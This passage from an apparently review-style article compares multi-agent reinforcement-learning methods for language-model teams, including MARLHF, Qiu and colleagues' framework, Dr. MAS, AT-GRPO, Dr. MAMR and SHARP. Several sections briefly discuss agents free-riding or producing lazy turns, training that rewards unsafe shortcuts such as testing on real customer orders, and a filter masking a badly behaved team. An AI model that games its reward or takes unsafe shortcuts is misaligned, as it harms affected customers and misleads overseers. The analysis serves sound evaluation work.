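One method, MARLHF, uses these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts a score for each attempt. It assumes that the annotator prefers attempt x to attempt y with probability

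1 / (1 + e^(R(y) − R(x))),

where R is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. MAGRPO then trains the agents on the predicted scores. The other method, MADPO, skips the reward model and directly makes the preferred attempt more likely relative to the rejected one.

In the main experiments, a hand-written reward function picked the better attempt, rather than people. For the summaries, it used much the same measures of length, shared words and transition words. The experiments therefore test how much the agents can learn from comparisons instead of scores, but not whether they learn what people want.

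| Training | TLDR score | Coding tests passed (%) | Correct function calls (%) | Plausible travel plans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, GRPO | 91.7 | 61.8 | 50.2 | 74.5 |
| Pair, MAGRPO with the original reward | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| Pair, MARLHF | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Pair, MADPO | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |

MADPO almost matched MAGRPO on summaries, but both preference methods scored at least 10 points below MAGRPO on coding and over 20 points below it on function calls. Some results were better when one larger model saw all the information and wrote both agents' parts, but this setup no longer has separate agents working in parallel.

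A central critic had helped when the reward was reliable, but it hurt performance when the reward was learned. Liu, Li and colleagues replaced MAGRPO in MARLHF with CoLLM-CC, which uses a central critic, and the TLDR score fell from 86.3 to 23.9. They suggest that the critic's errors add to those of the reward model.

The coding runs also produced free-riding when the agents learned from a fixed set of comparisons collected before training. One agent ended up doing all the work while the other stayed idle, and adding more comparisons did not help. The reward function used to make the comparisons gave up to 1.5 of its 4 points for properly using the helper, but the untrained models rarely did so, so the data contained few examples of cooperation. Collecting new comparisons as the agents improved raised MADPO's share of passed tests from 23.0% to 58.5%.

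Even the pair trained with MAGRPO on the original reward called the helper in only 37.9% of its solutions, so the main agent often worked alone. For the function-calling task, Liu, Li and colleagues added penalties for idle agents, duplicate calls and unnecessary calls. These penalties require some of the detailed reward design that a joint reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

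## A trained writing and coding team with speed, cost and safety in its reward

In the pairs that Liu and colleagues trained with MAGRPO, each agent wrote half of the result without seeing the other's half. Most agent teams instead pass work back and forth between roles. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) describes a framework for training such teams. Qiu and colleagues argue that language models often lack "collaborative awareness" and that existing frameworks rely too heavily on prompts and fixed rules. They posted the paper on 31 December 2025, after the IEEE conference ICFTIC 2025 had accepted it.

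Like MAGRPO, the framework models the team as a Dec-POMDP and trains it on a joint reward. It also restricts what the agents can do, and its reward depends on speed, communication and rule-breaking as well as quality.

### What the agents see and do

The team's roles include planner, writer, reviewer, coder and tester. One base model can play all of them, with a small set of extra weights for each role.

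The whole team shares the task brief, accepted pieces of work, approved facts from searches and a short log of changes. Each agent keeps its rough notes, to-do list and guesses to itself, so that a wrong guess does not end up in everyone's prompts. An agent's prompt contains the brief, the part of the document or code it is working on, and its own notes.

Agents learn what the others are doing from a running summary of decisions and obstacles that omits the full messages. Qiu and colleagues call it a "summary rail". In the CooperBench task where two agents disagreed about a default value in Jinja, a line in such a summary might have prevented the failure. But someone would have had to consider the default a decision worth recording, and neither agent saw that it mattered.

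The agents choose from a fixed set of actions. "Plan" creates or edits an outline of who does what. "Draft section" and "implement function" change only the part assigned to the agent, and a larger change needs a proposal and a reviewer's approval. "Integrate" merges approved pieces. "Lint" and "unit-test" run automatic checks, and an agent may use "repair" only after one of these checks fails. "Finalize" delivers the result and ends the run. A run can also end with a hand-off to a person or a timeout.

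Each agent also has a message budget that limits how much it talks, and a timer prompts agents to hand over their work. A monitor called the "coach" can pause the team if it detects an unproductive loop or a breach of the style rules. These measures address several of the most frequent failures in MAST, such as repeating steps and failing to recognize when to stop, and could do so without any training.

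### How training assigns credit

During training, a critic reads the full transcript, the tool logs and the unfinished work, and estimates whether the team is making progress. It can spot patterns that no single agent sees, such as a second review that adds nothing to the first.

To judge an agent's move, Qiu and colleagues compare the team's result with what the team would have achieved without that move. They call this a leave-one-out approach. They give no equation, but their description suggests an advantage of

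Aᵢ = R(all moves) − R(all moves except agent i's).

Suppose a reviewer's short comment helps a coder fix a fault. The code passes all ten tests with the comment and would have passed seven without it, so the reviewer's advantage is 1.0 − 0.7 = +0.3. If the tester then repeats the comment, the result does not change, so the tester's advantage is zero, or slightly negative if the reward penalises repetition. MAGRPO would give the reviewer and the tester the same advantage.

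Qiu and colleagues call their method GRPO and write that they "introduce" it, but the name belongs to the earlier algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, which compares whole attempts and uses no critic. "Leave-one-out" could also describe a version of that comparison, in which each attempt's baseline is the average of the other attempts:

Aₖ = Rₖ − (1/(G − 1)) Σⱼ≠ₖ Rⱼ.

If four attempts earn 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.0, the best attempt gets an advantage of 1.0 − 0.33 = +0.67. Every agent in that attempt gets the same advantage, including one that did nothing. The framework would discourage free-riding only if it uses the first equation.

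The paper's wording fits the first equation better, but the paper does not explain how the training program calculates what would have happened without a move. Repeating the rest of the task without each move would take a lot of computation, since an average run has 8.6 turns. The critic could estimate the result with less computation, but its errors would then affect the credit each agent receives. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research papers, raises the same problem. The reviewer asks whether the comparison is between agents, between attempts or both, and recommends adding a formal definition or pseudocode.

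Other parts of the training are more conventional. The program keeps standard GRPO's limits on how far the model can change. It varies the order of the roles so the team does not come to depend on, say, the planner always speaking first, and it lengthens episodes as training goes on.

### A reward with four parts

The joint reward combines four scores:

| Part | What raises or lowers it |
|---|---|
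| Quality | In writing, a sound structure and consistent style; in coding, the share of tests passed |
| Speed | Time taken, compared with other attempts in the same batch |
| Coordination cost | A penalty for redundant turns, overlong messages and reopening settled decisions |
| Compliance and safety | A penalty for format violations, unsafe tool calls, invented citations and drifting from the required style |

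Qiu and colleagues give coordination extra weight early in training to stop needless chatter, then shift the weight towards quality. They do not publish the weights, and in the abstract they mention only quality, speed and coordination cost.

Without the weights, nobody can tell how strongly the reward discourages unsafe behaviour. Suppose the team that builds the spreadsheet button can add 0.1 to its weighted quality score and 0.2 to its weighted speed score by testing on real customer orders. If the safety penalty is 0.25, the team still gains 0.05 by using the real orders, and training will reinforce the habit. If the penalty is 0.4, the team loses 0.1. Developers have to choose how large to make this penalty, just as they do with the penalty for a missed sepsis case.

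Scaling the scores could weaken the penalty further. Qiu and colleagues normalise each part of the reward within a batch so that none dominates, but they don't give the formula. If it is the one GRPO uses for advantages, a single violation in a batch of ten attempts would put that attempt's safety score 3.3 points below the others, and with five violations the gap would shrink to 2.0 points. If all ten attempts broke the rule, they would all get the same safety score, so the penalty would not discourage an unsafe habit that was present in every attempt from the start. A fixed penalty applied outside the normalisation would at least lower the reward for every violation.

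### The tests and the main results

Qiu and colleagues tested the framework on 150 writing prompts and 120 coding problems. The writing prompts were for technical reports, research proposals, executive summaries and how-to guides, and each came with a limited set of sources. The coding problems covered data structures, text and list handling, small programming interfaces and repairs to code that failed its tests.

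Three experts judged the writing with a short form that covered headings, paragraph length, consistent terminology and citation format. Hidden tests scored the code, with partial credit. The baselines for the trained team were a single model and a two-agent team built with AutoGen, an open-source framework in which agents work by conversation. All three systems used models of the same size and had the same tools and the same limits on calls and context.

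| Method | Speed relative to one model | Writing score (%) | Coding pass rate (%) | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.0 | 90.1 ± 2.1 | 61.3 ± 2.8 | 14.2 |
| AutoGen team | 1.8 | 94.2 ± 1.9 | 68.1 ± 2.5 | 11.3 |
| Trained team | 3.0 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 74.6 ± 2.1 | 8.6 |

The trained team led on every measure. Its leads over the single model, 8.6 points in writing and 13.3 in coding, are each nearly four times the combined standard error. Its leads over AutoGen are less certain. They are 4.5 points in writing and 6.5 in coding, each about twice the combined standard error (about 2.0 and 3.3 respectively). These estimates treat the systems' errors as independent. The paper does not state whether the error figures reflect repeated runs or differences between tasks.

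The writing score mostly measures form. A report with neat headings, uniform terms and correctly formatted citations could score well even if its facts were wrong. Structure and style also make up the quality part of the writing reward, so the team was trained on qualities this test measures, while the other two systems, as far as the paper describes them, were not. Qiu and colleagues mention a "lightweight review pass" for scoring drafts during training, but not who or what carried it out.

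The paper only partly explains the gain in speed. The trained team used roughly 18% to 22% fewer tokens. If agents generated text at a constant rate, 20% fewer tokens would make a team 1.25 times as fast, well short of three times. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain to agreeing on outlines earlier, which avoided rewriting, and to making small repairs when tests failed. Agents may also have worked in parallel or spent less time waiting for tools, but the paper does not break down the time this way.

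The trained team's lead over the single model barely changed with difficulty. It was 13.9 points on easy coding problems, 13.6 on medium ones and 13.4 on hard ones. But the single model scored 63.0% on the easy problems and 58.9% on the hard ones, so the hard problems were only slightly harder. The results therefore give little idea of how the team would handle work that a single model can seldom do. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that very long documents and large codebases could strain a design in which each agent sees only a small part of the work.

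The paper also identifies three recurring failures: planning for too long, repeating reviews, and testing so late that large repairs are needed. With training, these became about 41%, 36% and 29% less frequent, but the paper does not specify which system the reductions are measured against. The coach helped the agents recover from such failures by interrupting loops and directing them back to the evidence.

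### What the joint reward contributed

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system to see how much it mattered. Qiu and colleagues did this for the writing tasks only:

| Version of the trained team | Writing score (%) | Turns | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.7 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| Constant baseline instead of leave-one-out | 96.9 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| No penalty for coordination cost | 96.1 | 10.6 | 2.3 |
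| Local rewards only | 94.0 | 12.1 | 2.0 |

Replacing the joint reward with local rewards did the most damage, lowering the writing score by 4.7 points and making the team a third slower. This comparison is the framework's best evidence for a joint reward because both versions received training.

The paper's description of its controls covers the versions without the coordination penalty and without the leave-one-out baseline, but not the version with local rewards, so it is harder to know what those rewards were. Moving to local rewards may also have removed the coordination penalty. Removing that penalty alone lowered performance by 2.6 points, which is 55% of the loss from moving to local rewards. If the local rewards did lack the penalty, much of the joint reward's advantage would come from penalizing needless talk, which a developer could also do with local rewards. The paper also gives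 no error figures for the ablations, so the smaller differences may be partly due to chance.

With local rewards only, the team scored 94.0 for writing, about the same as the AutoGen team's 94.2, and was only slightly faster, even though it presumably still had the fixed actions, the summary of decisions, the coach and a full course of training. Two explanations fit this result. The framework's structure may do little for writing quality, in which case the joint reward produced almost all of the gain over AutoGen. Or the structure may help a great deal, and training on local rewards may have cancelled that benefit by teaching each agent to polish its own part.

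Testing the same team with the same actions, summary and coach, but no training, could separate the two explanations. A score near 94 would support the joint reward as the explanation, while a score near 98 would mean that training had added very little to the writing. The review on PREreview asks for nearly the same experiment and points out that the summary of decisions could be useful in teams without reinforcement learning.

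The missing test matters because team structure alone can produce gains this large. On CooperBench, the GPT-5.5 team with a lead agent beat the pair of equal agents by 11.3 points without any team training, whereas the trained team beat AutoGen in coding by 6.5 points. The teams in the AutoGen comparison may also have differed in size, because the AutoGen team had two agents while the framework describes five roles. The evaluation also lacks a control in which a single model is trained on the same tasks, so it can't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of training.

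### Details that a replication would need

Qiu and colleagues say in their introduction that reported gains in multi-agent reinforcement learning can vary widely with the implementation, and they call for careful, reproducible comparisons. Their own paper leaves out much of what another group would need to reproduce the work. It does not give the base model or its size, the number of attempts per task or the amount of training, and it has no equation for the group, the advantage or the reward. They mention fixed random seeds, prompt collections and ablation switches, but do not link to them.

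The paper also does not describe separate training and test tasks. If the team trained on the same 150 prompts and 120 problems used for the final scores, some of its lead could come from familiarity with those tasks. Hidden tests stop agents from fitting their code to the visible test cases, but the agents could still have practiced on the same problems.

It is also unclear whether the AutoGen team was trained. The paper introduces it as a conversational team with tools and describes no training, yet a chart of learning curves shows its scores improving over the training steps. If AutoGen was trained, the comparison would be between two ways of training a team; otherwise, there must be another reason its scores improved.

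The review on PREreview recommends acceptance with revisions. It correctly notes that the paper does not vary the weights in the reward. The ablation removes the coordination penalty entirely, so it does not show how sensitive the results are to the penalty's size, and no version removes the speed score or the safety penalty. But the review wrongly states that the paper lacks a comparison with AutoGen, when the main table includes one. It also praises the method for assigning credit without a separate network to estimate value, although the framework's critic is such a network.

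In February 2026, a second manuscript appeared under the same title, *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2026). Its abstract describes 6,000 episodes with two to four agents per task. It reports that tasks were completed 3.1 times faster, output consistency improved by 19.4% and the coding pass rate rose by 21.7%. The December paper's coding result, a rise from 61.3% to 74.6%, is also a relative increase of 21.7%. The writing figures do not match, since a rise from 90.1 to 98.7 is an increase of 9.5%. The abstract gives neither the base model nor the individual scores behind its percentages, so it does not fill the gaps in the earlier paper.

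### Safety without a safety result

This is the first training method covered so far whose reward penalizes unsafe actions. The framework also has a filter that screens tool calls and flags risky prompts. But Qiu and colleagues report no safety outcomes for any system, such as the number of unsafe tool calls, invented citations or format violations, so the results cannot show how training affected the team's safety.

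Even a total compliance score would be hard to interpret, because the penalty combines unsafe tool calls with minor lapses such as departing from the required style. A team could improve its score by fixing its formatting while making just as many unsafe calls. Counting unsafe calls separately would avoid this problem.

A useful test would include tasks in which an unsafe action saves time, such as copying real customer orders instead of inventing test data. Researchers could train one team with the safety penalty and another without it, then count how often each team tries the shortcut. The count should include calls that the filter blocks, because otherwise a good filter could make a badly behaved team look safe. That team might then do harm wherever the filter was missing or failed.

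### Headline figures close to MAGRPO's

The framework's three main results resemble figures that Liu and colleagues had reported for MAGRPO in August 2025, on other tasks.

| | MAGRPO, August 2025 | Qiu and colleagues, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 98.7% for structure, on summaries of Reddit posts | 98.7% for structure and style, on 150 writing prompts |
| Speed | 202.3 tokens per second, compared with 64.1 for one model (3.2 times) | 3.0 times the speed of one model |
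| Coding | 74.6% of tests passed on CoopHumanEval, over two turns | 74.6% pass rate on 120 problems |

The AAAI-26 version of the MAGRPO paper gives the coding figure as 75.0% and leaves the writing and speed figures unchanged. The figures alone do not show why the results are so close.

The two 98.7% scores also do not confirm each other, because the studies measured different things. MAGRPO's structure score came from a formula based on length and vocabulary, while three experts judged the writing in the later study. A single untrained model scored 43.8% for structure in the MAGRPO experiment, and the single model in the later study scored 90.1% for structure and style. Joint training therefore appears to have added about 55 points in the first study and fewer than 9 in the second.

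## Why the standard training algorithm becomes unstable in teams

MAGRPO and the framework of Qiu and colleagues both adapt GRPO, a single-model algorithm, to teams. Two research groups have since applied GRPO to teams unchanged and found that it can make a team worse or stop it working altogether. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to a baseline that all the agents share, while *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to comparing responses to different prompts.

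### One baseline for agents with different results

In a team, GRPO gives every response in an attempt the same advantage, based on the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. That average is a poor baseline for an agent that takes part in only some attempts, if those attempts tend to go better or worse than the rest.

Suppose a team makes 200 attempts at a task, and each time a router calls one of two specialists. It calls the first in 190 attempts, of which 19 succeed (10%), and the second in 10 attempts, of which 9 succeed (90%). A success earns 1 and a failure 0. With 28 successes in 200 attempts, the overall mean is 0.14 and the variance is 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.12. For the second specialist, the choice of baseline matters a great deal:

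| Second specialist | Shared baseline | Its own baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Standard deviation | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Advantage of a success | +2.48 | +0.33 |
| Advantage of a failure | −0.40 | −3.00 |
| Mean squared advantage | 5.5 | 1.0 |

To see where the 5.5 comes from, let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards, and μₖ and σₖ those of the rewards agent k receives. The distance between a reward R and the shared mean has two parts:

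R − μ = (R − μₖ) + (μₖ − μ).

Squaring this and averaging over agent k's responses gives σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)². The cross term disappears because R − μₖ averages to zero. Dividing by σ² gives the mean squared advantage:

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ² = (0.09 + 0.76²) / 0.1204 = 5.5.

The average squared size of the gradient, the set of changes a response makes to the model's weights, grows by about the same factor. Feng and colleagues add a correction for any link between a response's reward and the size of its gradient, which they report is usually small. The factor is only 0.76 for the first specialist, so the rarely used agent gets much larger updates.

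The shared baseline makes these updates noisier, but it does not bias them. If the second specialist chooses equally often between two wordings that succeed equally often, training should not change its preference. Its average advantage under the shared baseline is +2.19, so training strongly reinforces most of its responses. Over thousands of responses, the effects on the two wordings cancel out. But in a sample of ten, the specialist might use one wording six times and the other four times, and the update would favour the first even though it is no better. With the specialist's own baseline, the average advantage is zero, so such chance imbalances matter much less.

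Feng and colleagues propose Dr. MAS, which gives each agent its own mean and standard deviation. This brings the factor back to 1 and needs no extra attempts. It changes nothing if every agent acts the same number of times in every attempt, as in the MAGRPO pair that summarised Reddit posts, because each agent's average then equals the team's. One drawback is that a rarely used agent may act only once in a group, and its advantage is then zero because its single reward is also its average.

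### What separate baselines changed

Feng and colleagues tested the method on two teams. In the mathematics team, a solver proposes an answer and a verifier accepts it or asks for another try. In the search team, a verifier decides whether the team has enough information, then calls either a search agent or an answer agent. The agents shared one model in some runs and had separate models in others. The scores are average accuracy over 16 attempts per question.

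| Task and model | One shared model: GRPO | One shared model: Dr. MAS | Separate models: GRPO | Separate models: Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Dr. MAS did better than GRPO in all eight comparisons. The abstract gives relative gains of 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.2 and 5.3. Three-quarters of the search gain comes from one comparison, in which the GRPO run with separate 7B models collapsed. Without that comparison, the relative gain in search is about 5%.

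In the collapsed run, the size of the search agent's gradient rose above 80 and then became too large for the computer to represent. The team learned to stop calling the search agent. Training caused this coordination failure, since the untrained verifier did not avoid searching.

The shared baseline probably does not explain the whole collapse. Under the paper's formula, no advantage in a group of N attempts can exceed √(N − 1). The search runs used groups of five, which limits an advantage to 2, so the shared baseline could at most double the typical size of an agent's updates. Something else must have amplified the gradient, perhaps damage to the model from earlier updates.

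An experiment with the same team supports this. Giving each agent its own mean raised the score from 28.0 to 39.1, while giving each its own standard deviation instead raised it to 42.9. In the example with two specialists, however, a separate standard deviation alone would make the problem worse, raising the factor from 5.5 to 7.4. Feng and colleagues suggest that their agents differed more in the spread of their rewards than in the average. The paper gives only one score per version, so the second change could also have scored higher by chance. The experiment does show that either change prevents the collapse.

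Dr. MAS also helped when Feng and colleagues replaced GRPO with a related algorithm, GSPO. The average score of a search team with separate 3B models rose from 34.0 to 37.1.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Zhao and colleagues trace the instability to how GRPO scores each response against others. This comparison is fair only if all the responses answer the same prompt. Suppose the team building the spreadsheet button makes four attempts. In the first turn, the coder reads the same request in every attempt. By the second turn, the coder's prompt in one attempt contains nearly finished code with one failing test, while in another it contains code that does not run. If the attempt with the nearly finished code succeeds, GRPO credits the coder's second response, although the success was mostly due to the code it started from.

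Comparing only responses to identical prompts does not solve this by itself. After the first turn, each prompt is unique, so each response is alone in its group and has an advantage of zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed how the training program collects responses. Their method, AT-GRPO (the letters stand for "agent" and "turn"), works like this:

1. An agent receives its prompt and writes four candidate responses.
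2. The program scores all four at once and calculates their advantages relative to one another.
3. The candidate with the highest score becomes the agent's actual response.
4. The next agent's prompt includes this response, and that agent writes four candidates of its own.

Every comparison now involves one agent, one turn and one prompt. This also removes the shared baseline that Feng and colleagues criticise. For two agents and four turns, the method needs 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 responses, compared with 680 if every candidate led to four more at the next turn, as in MAGRPO.

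The saving depends on scoring a response before the team has finished. AT-GRPO adds a local reward for the agent's own part to the joint reward. For example, a coder earns a local reward for the tests its code passes, and a tester earns one for writing tests that a known correct solution passes.

Zhao and colleagues prove that always continuing with the highest-scoring candidate is optimal, as long as a higher score now never means a lower chance of success later. That condition can easily fail. In Sokoban, a puzzle game where a player pushes boxes onto targets, filling one target early can block the way to another. The agents also train on situations that follow the best of four responses, but in use they have to continue from their first response.

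### Why planning improved so much

In the paper's headline result, scores on planning tasks rose from 14.0–47.0% with single-agent RL to 96.0–99.5% with team training. The average gains over a single trained agent were smaller in coding (3.87 to 7.62 points) and mathematics (9.0 to 17.93 points). The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The Plan-Path task is to find a route through a grid, and the last two columns each average three benchmarks.

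| Method | Sudoku | Sokoban | Plan-Path | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GRPO | 54.0 | 14.0 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 33.3 |
| Team, untrained | 72.0 | 16.0 | 71.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 |
| Team, GRPO | 99.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 24.9 | 37.7 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, shared model | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 31.4 | 47.3 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, separate models | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 32.6 | 51.2 |

The headline range leaves out the single agent's 54% on Sudoku, although the 99.5% at the other end is the team's Sudoku score.

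Part of the planning gain comes from the team's design. One agent writes Python code, and the other checks the output and chooses the moves. A few lines of code for a standard search algorithm can solve any small grid, whereas the single agent, as the paper describes it, had to choose its moves directly. Even without training, the team solved 71% of the Plan-Path tasks, compared with 47% for the trained single agent.

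Being able to write code was not enough to solve most Plan-Path tasks. Using the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, Zhao and colleagues trained the two Plan-Path agents separately. The agents solved 11.0% and 14.5% of the tasks alone, and 16.0% when combined. Two agents trained together solved 96.0%. When the researchers swapped these two agents' roles, the score fell to 6.0%, so each had learned a job that the other could not do.

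In a Sokoban game, the coding agent correctly worked out a path for the box. Before training, the planning agent followed that path itself and walked into a wall. The two agents had interpreted the same list of moves differently, much as the grid manager and the public-relations agent did with the word "stable". After training, the planning agent first moved behind the box and then pushed it along the path.

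Detailed rewards had only a small effect on scores. The Plan-Path reward included a signal for moves on a shortest route, which nearly reveals the answer. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only final success and correct formatting, the Plan-Path score fell from 93% to 89%, the Sokoban score fell by 3 points, and the Sudoku score did not change.

Ordinary GRPO already took the 8B team to 99% on Sudoku and 96% on Plan-Path, so AT-GRPO's new way of grouping responses does not explain most of the headline improvement. Its large additional gain was on Sokoban, from 30% to 96–98%.

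Coding and mathematics offer better evidence for the diagnosis. Ordinary GRPO lowered the untrained 8B team's score on all six benchmarks, while AT-GRPO raised it on all six, though by less than half a point on one. In coding, AT-GRPO added at most 2.6 points to the untrained team's average, so most of the team's 7.6-point lead over the trained single agent existed before any team training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's developers had already trained it heavily on code and mathematics, and that problems in these fields are more varied than Plan-Path grids, which can all be solved with a single algorithm.

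The extra computation was moderate. On coding tasks, a round of training took about 10 minutes for the team and 5 for the single agent. On games, the team generated its responses in 1.5 minutes and the single agent in 2.8, because the team solved the puzzles in fewer turns.

Feng and colleagues compared Dr. MAS with AT-GRPO on three mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen3-8B. Dr. MAS scored higher on all three when the agents shared a model. With separate models, it scored higher on two, but got 44.6 to AT-GRPO's 57.0 on the third, a competition exam with 30 problems. The two methods used different training problems and workflows, so the comparison does not show which diagnosis matters more.

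Errors in the reward can also make training unstable. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that automatic graders sometimes give wildly wrong scores. If nine attempts score 0.5 and a grading error gives the tenth a 10, the average is 1.45, so training discourages the nine normal attempts. Their method replaces the average with an estimate that extreme scores hardly affect. Dr. MAS and AT-GRPO don't guard against this problem because they still subtract an ordinary average.

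### Agents that stop contributing

Stable updates do not prevent free-riding. Zhang and colleagues found that a reasoning agent produced copied and blank turns, which they call "lazy" behaviour. The agent and its planning partner came from ReMA, an existing training framework that divides each turn's contribution to the update by the number of turns in the conversation.

Dividing by the number of turns was meant to stop long conversations from dominating training, but it also favors short ones. Suppose two conversations both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/6 in the long one, so training reinforces the short conversation's turns three times as strongly. Early in training, blank or copied turns tend to occur in short conversations, so the agents learn to produce more of them.

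Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that the same bias penalises short conversations more heavily when they fail, although they write that it protects them. The theorem concerns the size of the update, so a failed short conversation also gets the larger weight, which reduces the probability of its turns more. The bias should therefore favour laziness mainly on problems that the planning agent can solve by itself.

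The remedy, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes. It drops the division by the number of turns. It also rewards each turn for its influence on the next. To measure this, it hides the turn, checks how much the probability of the next one changes, and averages the result over similar turns in other attempts. Finally, it lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards it for doing so if hiding that work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

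| Average over seven mathematics benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GRPO | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Pair, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Pair, ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Pair, Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

With ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, and the reward collapsed to zero after 150 training steps. With Dr. MAMR, both agents' influence grew and training stayed stable. Removing the influence reward from the 7B version lowered its average on four of the benchmarks by 6.4 points, restoring the division by turns lowered it by 5.1, and removing the restart option lowered it by 2.8. Two of the four benchmarks are small, so a few problems account for much of these differences.

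The influence measure needs extra calculations with the model, but no extra attempts. Its weakness is that a confident mistake can influence the next turn as much as a good idea does, and only the reward for the final answer distinguishes the two.

### Credit for what each agent adds

Rewarding each agent for its own contribution addresses free-riding more directly. COMA, a 2018 method from classical multi-agent learning, does this by comparing the team's result with a baseline that isolates the effect of one agent's action (*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

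The standard way to divide a result among contributors is the Shapley value, from game theory. Each agent's credit is the average of what it adds over every order in which the agents could join the team. As *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) explains, interchangeable agents get equal credit, an agent that adds nothing gets none, and the credits add up to the team's result.

Suppose a coder working alone passes 60% of the tests. A report from either of two testers raises this to 100%, and a second report adds nothing. Removing either tester leaves the result at 100%, so a simple leave-one-out comparison gives both testers zero credit. The Shapley value instead averages each agent's contribution over the six orders in which the three can join the team. A tester adds 0.4 only in the one order where it joins after the coder and before the other tester, so each tester's credit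 is 0.4 / 6 ≈ 0.07, and the coder's is about 0.87.

An exact calculation needs the team's result for every possible subset of agents, which means 8 subsets for three agents and 1,024 for ten. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) therefore uses an approximation that needs less computation in its training method, SHARP. A planner splits a research question among workers, and SHARP makes a leave-one-out comparison by hiding one worker's contribution at a time. The worker's credit is how much the team's score then falls, and it is negative if the score rises. Each worker's reward combines the joint reward, this credit and a score for valid tool calls. The planner receives a share of its workers' positive credits. The method needs one extra evaluation per worker for every attempt, and it has the same problem with the two testers. It also keeps the other agents' messages unchanged, so the comparison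 doesn't measure how they would have behaved without the hidden worker.

Across four sets of research questions, SHARP scored 32.56 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 30.81 for the best team trained without such credit. This 1.75-point lead is much smaller than the 14.05% average improvement over multi-agent systems reported in the abstract. On one of the sets, the score rose from 47.00 to 47.60 with credit for only the planner, to 48.00 with credit for only the workers, and to 50.76 with credit for both.

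Training with SHARP reduced the share of harmful worker calls from 5.48% to 4.40% and raised the share of useful ones from 11.03% to 12.96%. The remaining calls, about 83%, made no measurable difference to the answer. A call counts as harmful here if the answer would have been right without it, whether or not the call was unsafe. This way of assigning credit could even make a team less safe. If the planner in the spreadsheet project forbids tests on real customer orders and the team then misses a fault, hiding the planner's objection would improve the result. The objection would therefore receive negative credit, and training would discourage it more precisely than a joint reward could.

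Credit can be assigned even more finely, to a single message. To find out how much the phone agent's silence contributed to the failed login, a training program could replay the conversation from that point with a message about the username format. With ten messages and three alternatives for each, one attempt requires 30 partial replays. Of the 84 works in the survey by Zhang, only C3 explicitly estimates credit for messages in this counterfactual way. AT-GRPO's four candidates are also alternative messages in the same situation, but the program scores them immediately and continues the conversation from only one.

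Li and colleagues avoid replays by comparing each agent's answers before and after criticism. Two agents each answer a question, criticise the other's answer and then revise their own. Each agent's reward is the score of its own revised answer plus a share of its partner's improvement. An agent receives a bonus if its criticism turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a penalty if it leads its partner to abandon a right answer. The agents produce both answers anyway, so calculating the credit takes almost no extra computation. However, an agent may get credit for a correction its partner would have made without help. Moonshot uses a simpler method, freezing Kimi's sub-agents and training only the orchestrator, so it doesn't have to divide credit among the sub-agents.

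## An orchestrator trained to run many agents at once

Because Moonshot trains only the orchestrator, it can work with far larger teams than those in the experiments described so far. In January 2026 the company released Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, with a mode called Agent Swarm, in which the model splits a task among sub-agents that run in parallel. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), describes the training. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, gives limits of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps per task.

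Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives finding the three leading YouTube creators in each of 100 subjects as an example of a task that suits this approach. A single agent would research the subjects one after another and might run out of room for its notes. The swarm gives each subject to a separate sub-agent and combines the results.

### Training only the orchestrator

The orchestrator can search and browse the web and run code. It also has two tools for managing sub-agents. One creates a sub-agent from a name and a description of its role, which the orchestrator writes because no roles are defined in advance. The other sends the sub-agent a task. Each sub-agent keeps its own working notes and returns a single message when it finishes.

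During training, the sub-agents run on earlier versions of the model with frozen weights, and only the orchestrator learns. The Kimi Team calls this Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). It avoids having to work out how much each sub-agent contributed to the result. The frozen sub-agents are part of the orchestrator's environment, much like a search engine. To save computation, training started with small models as sub-agents and moved to larger ones later.

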